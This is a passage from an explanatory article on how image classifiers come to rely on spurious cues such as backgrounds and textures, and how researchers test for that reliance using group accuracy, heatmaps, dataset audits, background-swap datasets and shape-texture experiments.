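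Of 1,000 ordinary test pictures, about 50 break the pattern. Classifier A mislabels those 50 and no others. Classifier B also mislabels about 50, but only two or three of them break the pattern. A developer who only counts the mistakes will therefore miss the difference, even though the individual test results contain evidence of it.

Test accuracy puts some limits on accuracy under intervention. With this dataset, a classifier that scores 95% could score anything from 50% to about 97% after the coin flips. Following the background alone gives only 95%, so a classifier that scores 99% must label at least 80% of the exceptions correctly. It would then score at least 90% after the coin flips. High test accuracy is therefore some evidence against heavy reliance, and in tests with altered backgrounds, more accurate models have tended to depend less on the background. But if only 1% of the pictures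 were exceptions, a classifier could score 99% and get every exception wrong.

If the correlation were perfect, the test set would contain no cows on sand or camels on grass. Classifier A would score 100% and look better than B. A version of B that never misread an animal would also score 100% and agree with A on every picture, so we couldn't tell them apart with any number of test pictures. If coin flips then decided the backgrounds, A would score 50% and the improved B would score 100%.

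### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues connect this with a lack of positivity, the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring. A dataset with no cows on sand lacks positivity.

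Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the best classifier for the training distribution has to use the cue, as with the blurred cow on sand. A structural conflict should produce the same fault in every network trained the same way. Under underspecification, a classifier without the fault would do just as well on the test, and arbitrary details of training determine whether the developer gets that classifier or a faulty one.

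When the animal and the background disagree, the classifier that combined them has a confidence of 0.5 for each label. A very slight shift towards the background makes its predictions identical to classifier A's, and a very slight shift towards the animal makes them identical to B's. Both versions have a test accuracy of 95% and practically the same held-out loss, 0.083. If coin flips decided the backgrounds, the version that favors the background would score 50% and the other would score 95%.

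D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of these images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated copies. Pairs of networks also disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary images, despite their nearly equal accuracy.

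More data and larger networks did not remove the variation. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 much larger networks pretrained on a far bigger collection of images. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, but on images with greatly reduced contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Pixelation and low contrast are not spurious cues, so these results show only that test accuracy does not determine a model's other behaviour. The same work has more direct evidence about reliance, but from language models. The researchers trained 100 of them to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds, and all did about equally well on the ordinary test. They then compared each model's ratings when a sentence mentioned a man, a woman or someone in a given profession. The correlation between a model's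 gender associations for professions and American employment statistics was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others.

### Accuracy group by group

A developer could calculate accuracy separately for each group instead of averaging. Twenty-five images of cows on sand would be enough to reveal classifier A's reliance, because A would get all of them wrong while B would get about 24 right.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds that became a standard test of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes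 of the four groups, but assign them to the groups in reverse order. Since Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, the correct sizes are:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A ResNet-50 with standard training labelled all of these 4,795 training pictures correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, but the researchers computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, as in the formula for test accuracy. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so if they were the worst group, their 40% error rate lowered the average by about half a percentage point.

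Small differences in average accuracy went with much larger ones in the worst group. With a far stronger penalty on large weights, the average was 95.7% and the worst-group accuracy 21.3%. After a single pass through the training data, they were 93.8% and 6.7%. The average can also point the wrong way. For celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the stronger penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer choosing between these two networks by average accuracy would have picked the wrong one for the worst group. (Some training methods raise worst-group accuracy considerably, but they usually need group labels too.)

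Reporting accuracy by group is therefore an improvement, but it works only for a cue that someone has thought of and recorded for each test picture. Nobody had recorded the source tags on the horse photographs, and few people would think of recording JPEG settings. Each additional cue also multiplies the number of groups. Five yes-or-no attributes and two labels make 64 groups, the number that Sagawa and colleagues used in one experiment. A test set of 1,000 pictures would average fewer than 16 per group.

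The rare groups also have to contain enough pictures for accuracy on them to be measured precisely. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set for this reason, which they could do only because they were making the pictures themselves. The test set has 5,794 pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). If it had kept the training proportions, about 68 of them would show waterbirds on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% on those pictures would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

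Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. On test pictures that included all four bird-background groups, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the training data had no correlation, 73.8% when 95% of the birds matched their backgrounds, and 38.4% when all of them did. An ordinary held-out set for the last version would have contained no mismatched birds, so group accuracies on it could not have revealed the problem. When the researchers put the birds on a plain grey background, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 94%. The network trained on the perfect correlation had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

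Even with plenty of pictures, a gap in accuracy between groups may have nothing to do with the cue. Suppose the cows on sand are mostly far from the camera, and classifier B recognises only 70% of them, compared with 95% of the cows on grass. The gap would look like reliance on the background, even though B doesn't use it. If the cows on sand were mostly close-ups instead, a classifier that did use the background might show no gap.

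Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because the researchers intervened by choosing each bird's background. Its group accuracies are therefore better evidence of reliance than those from ordinary photographs would be. In the celebrity portraits, blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, make-up and lighting as well as gender, and worst-group accuracy can't separate the effects of these differences.

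### What heatmaps can suggest

Heatmaps seem able to reveal cues that nobody thought to record. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

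The researchers showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then asked again after showing them the same pictures with explanations from LIME. This method fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture and highlights the parts that matter most. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

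The experiment shows that an explanation can help people notice an obvious cue, but its conditions were favourable. The classifier relied almost entirely on the snow, and the ten pictures included an exception of each kind. Nearly half the students had mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look. LIME also isn't purely observational, since it tests the classifier on altered copies of the picture to work out which parts matter.

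The horse photographs are a better example of discovery, because nobody had planted the source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the tags too, so relying on the tags raised test accuracy. The heatmap only suggested this reliance, which the researchers confirmed by cutting and pasting the tag.

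The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with this classifier accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into clusters, several of which corresponded to different ways of recognising an aeroplane. They then changed the padding method, which strongly affected the network's output.

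Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanation methods on networks they had already shown to rely on a spurious cue. They trained the networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class.

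To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the network didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and one with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. If grass were the cue for "cow", classifier A would score 1 and classifier B would score 0. Adding the cue is an intervention, so the researchers needed an intervention to know which answers from the explanation methods were right.

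When a network relied on the hospital tag, its heatmaps highlighted the tag, but the heatmaps of normal networks often highlighted it too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. For the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 with networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 with networks that did not. Three more elaborate methods scored higher with the networks that relied on it, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

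TCAV, which scores a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, did better than the heatmaps. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. Its false alarm in the coloured-bar experiment involved a network trained on correlated data. If the normal networks here were trained on data without the added cue, that may explain the difference. TCAV also missed the blur, and it can only test concepts chosen in advance.

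A study with 200 people gave similar results. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median ratings were:

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
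|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty classifiers. With influential training pictures, the median was 3 for normal classifiers too, so people were as cautious about good classifiers as about bad ones. This result is compatible with the husky experiment, in which the cue was obvious and the students saw pictures that broke the pattern. A developer looking for an unknown cue may not have either advantage.

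### Auditing the dataset before training

Another approach is to look for likely cues in the data before training. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that does this. In one example, skin pictures came from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic treated mainly patients at high risk of skin cancer, and one regularly put rulers in its pictures to track how lesions grew. A classifier could therefore learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer.

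The method, as Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, set it out, takes each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture, and measures two things. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, calculated as the mutual information

H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers also adjust this for chance and for the number of categories. Detectability is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the picture. If the label affects the picture, as a disease does, they train this network separately on the pictures with each label, so that it can't simply recognise the disease and guess the attribute from that.

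In the cow and camel example, the uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit, and knowing the background reduces it to 0.29 bits. The background's utility is therefore about 0.71 bits before any adjustment, and its detectability would be close to the maximum. The audit would rightly flag the background as a risk, but it would give the same result whether the developer then trained classifier A or classifier B, because both measures describe the data, not the trained classifier.

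Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures labelled "benign" or "malignant". The year and the picture's original height and width had the highest utility, at about 0.05 each. All three were highly detectable, at 0.86 to 0.89, even though every picture had been resized to the same dimensions. The researchers suggest that image size is a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour had a utility of zero, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis in this dataset.

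A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so they also estimated how much damage such a cue could do. They added an artificial mark to the pictures, varied how well it matched the diagnosis, and trained a classifier on each version. They then tested the classifiers on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a malignant picture a higher score than a benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a mark about as useful as the year, the AUC fell by around 0.2. This drop is an approximate upper limit for a fully visible cue and does not show that any classifier relies on the year.

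The audit can't flag a ruler unless someone has recorded which images contain one. It also can't distinguish a spurious cue from a core feature, since a core feature should also have high utility and detectability. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the results as hypotheses for experts to assess.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, checks such hypotheses against trained models. The researchers inserted artificial marks into medical images, varied how strongly the marks were associated with the label, and trained hundreds of models. They measured how much each model depended on the marks by comparing its performance on true counterfactual images. The audit reliably identified the marks that caused bias, including some that were almost invisible.

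## Tests that change the background or the texture

One way to test whether a classifier uses the background is to cut a cow out of a picture of a pasture and paste it onto sand. If the output changes from "cow" to "camel", the cause may be the sand or the cutting, which leaves rough edges and can remove a hoof or leave grass around the legs. Pasting the cow onto a different pasture as well controls for this, because the two pasted pictures have the same kind of damage and differ only in the ground.

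Suppose cutting out animals and pasting them onto new backgrounds makes some of them unrecognisable, so that classifier B, which uses only the animal, drops from 95% to 85% on any background. A developer who compared the original photographs with animals on random backgrounds would see a loss of 10 points and might wrongly blame the background. The damage doesn't affect classifier A, which uses only the background. A still scores 95% if each new background comes from another picture of the same kind of animal, but it scores 50% if the backgrounds come equally often from cow and camel pictures, as it did after the coin flips.

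### Nine classes on new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, a preprint, built this control into a dataset called ImageNet-9. They took ImageNet pictures that came with a box marking the object and sorted them into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 450 test pictures, so guessing gives 11%. They used a program called GrabCut to trace the object's outline, and made seven edited versions of the dataset:

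| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with repeated background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class on the list |

The researchers checked the test images by hand and removed those with badly traced objects or a second dog outside the bounding box. They covered objects by repeating a strip of background from the same image. They avoided using neural networks to fill the gaps, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

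Networks trained only on the versions without objects reached about 40% to 50%, both on test pictures of the same sort and on the original photographs. The backgrounds therefore contain a good deal of information about the class. Some of the accuracy probably comes from the size of the object, which the covered area can reveal. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a real background, still got about 23% on the background-only pictures. (No-FG leaves the object's silhouette visible, so it doesn't isolate the background either.)

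High accuracy on backgrounds alone shows that the dataset's backgrounds predict the class, but not that a network trained on whole pictures relies on them when the object is also present. To test for this reliance, Xiao and colleagues ran ordinary networks on the mixed versions. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with another background from the same class, and 76.3% with a background from a random class.

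The total loss is about 20 points, but only the last 6 measure reliance on the background's class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the damage from the editing should cancel out when they are compared. With 4,050 test pictures, a gap of 6 points is far too large to be chance. If the random background comes from the object's own class one time in nine, the effect of a background from a wrong class is slightly larger, at nearly 7 points.

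The first 14 points are harder to interpret because they include damage from the editing and remnants of the old background around the object, but may also include some reliance on the background. The class "bird" covers 52 of ImageNet's original categories, so a seabird can be placed in a forest and still count as having a background of the right class. A network that had learned to associate gulls with the sea would lose accuracy at this step, and the background gap would not measure that reliance.

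A second ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet's pictures of these nine classes, makes the difficulty clearer. Here are both networks beside the two imaginary classifiers:

| Classifier | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| B (animal only), with damage | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

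The two networks are almost equally accurate on the originals and on random backgrounds, but the network trained on all of ImageNet has a background gap of 6.0 points and the other has a gap of 14.3. They also differ on backgrounds alone, where the first scored 17.8% and the second 43.6%. A developer who looked only at the drop in accuracy from the originals to random backgrounds would have thought the two networks relied equally on backgrounds.

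Both networks received the same edited pictures, so the first step can't be a fixed correction for damage from the editing. Most likely, a background of the right class helped the second network when the cutting had damaged the object, much as grass helps classifier A.

Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet gave a smaller gap. One possibility was that distinguishing many similar categories forces a network to rely on the object. To test this, they trained networks on the same pictures divided into 9 or 144 classes, but the gap was only 2.3 points smaller with 144. Varying the amount of training data, from a quarter of the basic ImageNet-9 set to four times its size, barely affected the gap.

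They also estimate that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needs the background for about 35% of the test pictures, meaning those it labelled correctly in the original but wrongly once the object was placed on a random background. The comparison doesn't control for the editing, so the 35% presumably includes some objects that were hard to recognise after being cut out.

### Choosing the worst background

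Tests with random backgrounds measure the average effect of changing the background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier output the background's class. The most misleading backgrounds from insect pictures made a ResNet-50 output "insect" for up to 52% of the objects that weren't insects, though most insect backgrounds had a much weaker effect.

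The 87.5% figure is compatible with an accuracy of about 76% on random backgrounds because a search tries many backgrounds for each object. The test set contains 3,600 pictures from the eight classes other than the object's own. If each of their backgrounds had an independent 0.06% chance of causing a misclassification, a search through all of them would succeed for 88% of objects. Real backgrounds are not independent in this way, but the calculation shows how a search can succeed for most objects even if each background rarely causes an error.

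The count also includes errors that have little to do with the background. If cutting out a beetle-shaped car makes it look like an insect on every background, each insect background appears to have fooled the classifier. The nine-class ResNet-50 misclassified about a tenth of the objects even on backgrounds of their own class, so such errors could contribute to the count. The 87.5% is best read as how often someone free to choose the background could make the classifier fail with these edited pictures.

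### More accurate classifiers

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks classified images better from backgrounds alone, but lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. The least accurate of the five networks in their main comparison scored 67.9% on ImageNet and 15.7% on backgrounds alone, with a background gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 80.0% and 20.6%, with a gap of 7.8 points. The gap didn't always shrink as accuracy rose, since the ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five although two others were more accurate.

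These findings are compatible because, as with the blurred cow, a good classifier uses the background when the object is missing or unclear but seldom needs it when the object is clearly visible. Training on randomised backgrounds narrowed the gap much further.

### CLIP and photographs of animals in unusual places

The networks above learned to assign labels from a fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture with a short description of each possible label, so researchers can test it without training it on the test's classes.

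*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large version of CLIP scored 91.9% on Mixed-Rand, which places objects on random backgrounds. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 scored 81.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 76.3%. The background gap can't be calculated from these scores without the matching scores on Mixed-Same.

Older tests still found strong effects in particular cases. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water:

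| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Every bird in this test is a cut-out, so damage from pasting can't easily explain the differences. CLIP had not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association between birds and their surroundings from the captioned pictures it trained on. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and it labelled about 42% of the spiders on beaches correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

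*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to the background around the object. On a set of loggerhead turtle pictures, accuracy fell from 97% to 23% for a ResNet-50 and from 85% to 31% for CLIP. This method has an advantage over cutting and pasting because it leaves the turtle's own pixels unchanged. However, noise disturbs the picture as well as removing information, so a network might do badly for reasons unrelated to the sea. The researchers also picked a background feature that they already considered spurious for turtles, so the result is weak evidence about the average class.

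Researchers made the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to look for spurious correlations in CLIP. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP does well on the common backgrounds and considerably worse on the uncommon ones. The photographs are real, so they have no rough edges from pasting an animal onto a new background. But the two groups show different individual animals, perhaps at different distances or in different poses, so the background is not the only thing that changes.

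Rubinstein and colleagues tested how much the background affects CLIP's accuracy. They used a separate program to outline the objects in each photograph, replaced everything outside the chosen outline with grey, and enlarged what was left. If the background had caused the whole difference in accuracy between animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, this should have eliminated it. Instead, the difference fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The researchers conclude that the animals on uncommon backgrounds are probably harder to recognise for other reasons.

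The background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared, because enlarging the animals would help the uncommon half more if the animals there were smaller. But some of the remaining 8.5 points could come from worse outlines, for instance if animals in unusual surroundings are harder to trace. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline as extra information. This is weaker evidence about the photographs, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

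The program found several objects in each picture, and the researchers kept the outline of the one for which CLIP had the highest confidence in the correct label. This method favours correct answers and works only if the label is already known. On Mixed-Rand, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2%, but choosing the outline without the label lowered accuracy to 88.6%. The choice hardly mattered for CounterAnimal, where the difference without using the label was 8.8 points.

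The backgrounds in ImageNet-D, a harder benchmark, had a much larger effect. CLIP correctly classified only 17.6% of the pictures in the benchmark's background section. With the background removed, it scored 68.0%, or 60.4% when the researchers chose the object's outline without using the label. LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts pictures, scored 73.3% with the backgrounds left in. The same CLIP model can therefore look robust on Mixed-Rand and very fragile on another set of backgrounds, so it is risky to treat either score as a measure of its general reliance on backgrounds.

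*From What to How* (2025) compares CLIP with simpler linear classifiers and finds that CLIP is less affected by spurious visual cues, especially in its larger versions. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous labels, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with words that appear in the picture. Learning from captions introduced a new source of error, since a linear classifier trained on numbered classes doesn't use the word "crane" at all.

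*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) puts all 33 of its classes on the same set of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes, so the background carries no information about the label. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the CounterAnimal photographs for a harsher test. It trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each species on only one kind of background, and then includes the reversed combinations in the test. A classifier that relies on the background will fail, but the photographs are unedited, so a failure could have another cause.

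CLIP dates from 2021, and general-purpose systems have improved greatly since then, so its scores on these tests are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

### Setting shape against texture

Texture is harder to test than background because it covers the object itself. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed the cue-conflict test to get around this. They used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give objects of one class the texture of a different class. One picture has the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks such as ResNets, which detect the same small patterns all over a picture, mostly classified them by texture.

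The earlier paper *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* found similar results in a test of one network on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object. The network's top answer matched the shape for only 5 of them, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its possible labels. The network did better on manufactured objects than on animals, for which texture counted more than shape.

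Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to three features of the cue-conflict test. The transferred "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline, so a network that labels an image "chair" when the texture comes from a chair may have recognised part of the chair's shape. The style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's class a larger share of the picture. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

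The first two objections concern the networks and the third concerns the people, but all three would mean that the contrast is exaggerated, though by how much is a separate question. A newer experiment, reported in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, suggests that the contrast doesn't depend entirely on style transfer. It used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, made from computer models of objects. When the outer contour was the only information about shape, five leading networks classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so about 44% of the answers that matched either one were texture answers. People classified correctly by shape in 87% of trials and by texture in 56%.

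However, the researchers told the people whether to go by shape or by texture, so the people's two percentages measure how well they could use each cue, not which one they preferred. The comparison still shows that people were better at recognising these shapes, because their 87% exceeds the networks' shape and texture answers combined. It also shows that "texture bias" can be a relative term, since these networks matched the shape more often than the texture.

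### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the cue a classifier follows when shape and texture conflict may not be one it needs. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each label. An elephant's outline gives "elephant" 3 points and its skin gives 4, while a cat's outline gives "cat" 3. The classifier will always label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", so it shows a complete preference for texture. But if someone smooths away the skin texture in a picture of an ordinary elephant, the outline still gives "elephant" 3 points and every other label gets none, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

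Conversely, a classifier might follow the outline in every conflict between a zebra and a car but still need the stripes to tell a zebra from a horse. Removing the stripes would then cause many mistakes that the conflict test did not reveal.

In both examples, changing the texture can change the output, so the classifiers rely on texture in some sense. But replacing a cue with a misleading one tests whether that cue can override the others, while weakening it tests whether the others are enough without it. Measurements of reliance on texture are comparable only if they use the same kind of change.

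Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a paw. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names without icons.

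The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
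| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with local shape disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like a dependence on texture. CLIP's results were closest to people's in all four conditions.

The edits to shape and texture were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between them. In the researchers' measurements on ImageNet pictures, with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could keep 80% of its accuracy when half of the texture is removed and still fail badly when the rest is removed too. Shuffling also creates straight edges between pieces that don't belong together. The researchers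 acknowledge that their edits only reduce a feature and may introduce artefacts.

Comparing people with networks in the same column is safer, since they saw the same pictures, but the choice of pictures may still matter. The researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the most confidence, so the originals were unusually easy for that kind of network. The standard ResNet-50 still lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost about a fiftieth. The network therefore depended more on texture than people did, even if local shape mattered more to it than texture.

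Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the older view, arguing that feedforward convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture and that more data or altered training images won't fix this. Burgert's two ResNet-50s count against the strong form of this claim. They have the same architecture, but modern training raised the share of accuracy retained from 28% to 62% after the loss of local shape, and from 80% to 87% after texture was reduced.

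That evidence is also limited, because modern training often includes pictures with pieces covered up or otherwise altered. A network may cope with shuffled pieces partly because it was trained on similar images. Recognising an object from scattered fragments also doesn't require perceiving its whole shape. Kayyam could therefore accept every number in the table and still maintain that these networks don't perceive whole shapes.

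### Silhouettes and whole shapes

A study in the journal *iScience* in September 2026 tested the recognition of whole shapes more directly. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's details but destroyed its usual outline.

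None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and they did worse than people whenever they had to rely on the silhouette alone. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports that current models have trouble recognising things by their overall shape when parts of the image are distorted.

This is compatible with CLIP's near-human results in Burgert's experiment, because the two experiments test different abilities. Shuffling a picture removes shape but keeps colour and texture, so it tests how well a classifier manages without shape, whereas a silhouette tests how well it manages with shape alone. A classifier that can use several cues interchangeably may do well on shuffled pictures and still do poorly on silhouettes.

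The *iScience* study is consistent with networks recognising some silhouettes. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), AI tools recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, which the researchers counted among the easy tasks. These two simple examples show that a network doesn't always need surface detail, but they can't be used to estimate the average over 48 categories.

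Doshi (2025) isolates the arrangement of parts in another way, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. Rearranging the pieces turns one object into another, so the local detail stays the same and only the arrangement changes. This is close to an ideal intervention on overall shape, with the advantage that the correct answer changes too. Doshi argues for networks that combine local texture with overall shape, rather than forcing a choice between the two.

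### Whether texture is a spurious cue

An elephant's skin is part of the animal, unlike the background in a photo of a cow, so a classifier that uses the skin is relying on a core feature in the ordinary sense.

It makes more sense to treat an animal's body as the core feature, and its shape and texture as two aspects of it, than to judge each property separately. Applied to texture alone, the causal definition seems to make wool a spurious cue, because shearing a sheep removes most of its texture without changing the correct label. But the same reasoning would make shape spurious, since a cat curled up in a ball is still a cat. If the label names a species, almost any single visible property can change without changing the label, so hardly anything in the picture would count as core.

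Texture is sometimes part of what a label means. A tabby is a cat with a particular coat, so a classifier that used only shape could not distinguish it from a black cat of the same build. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which can be a real sign of disease. Making these networks ignore texture or colour could make them less accurate.

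The correct label for the conflicting pictures is unclear. Someone who sees a cat's outline filled with elephant skin may reasonably say "cat", but the picture contains real evidence for both animals, and style transfer spreads the skin over the background as well. Calling "elephant" a mistake assumes that shape defines the label. Without that assumption, the test measures how a classifier weighs two core features, and its results can't be combined with those from background tests as evidence of the same fault.

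Texture can be spurious when it lies outside the object, like the grain of the sand under a camel. A classifier can also fail by depending too much on the object's own texture. Wool is a legitimate cue for sheep, but a classifier that needs it will miscount a flock after shearing, so a farmer who wants to count them then has good reason to test for this failure.

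## Tests that compare an image with its counterfactual

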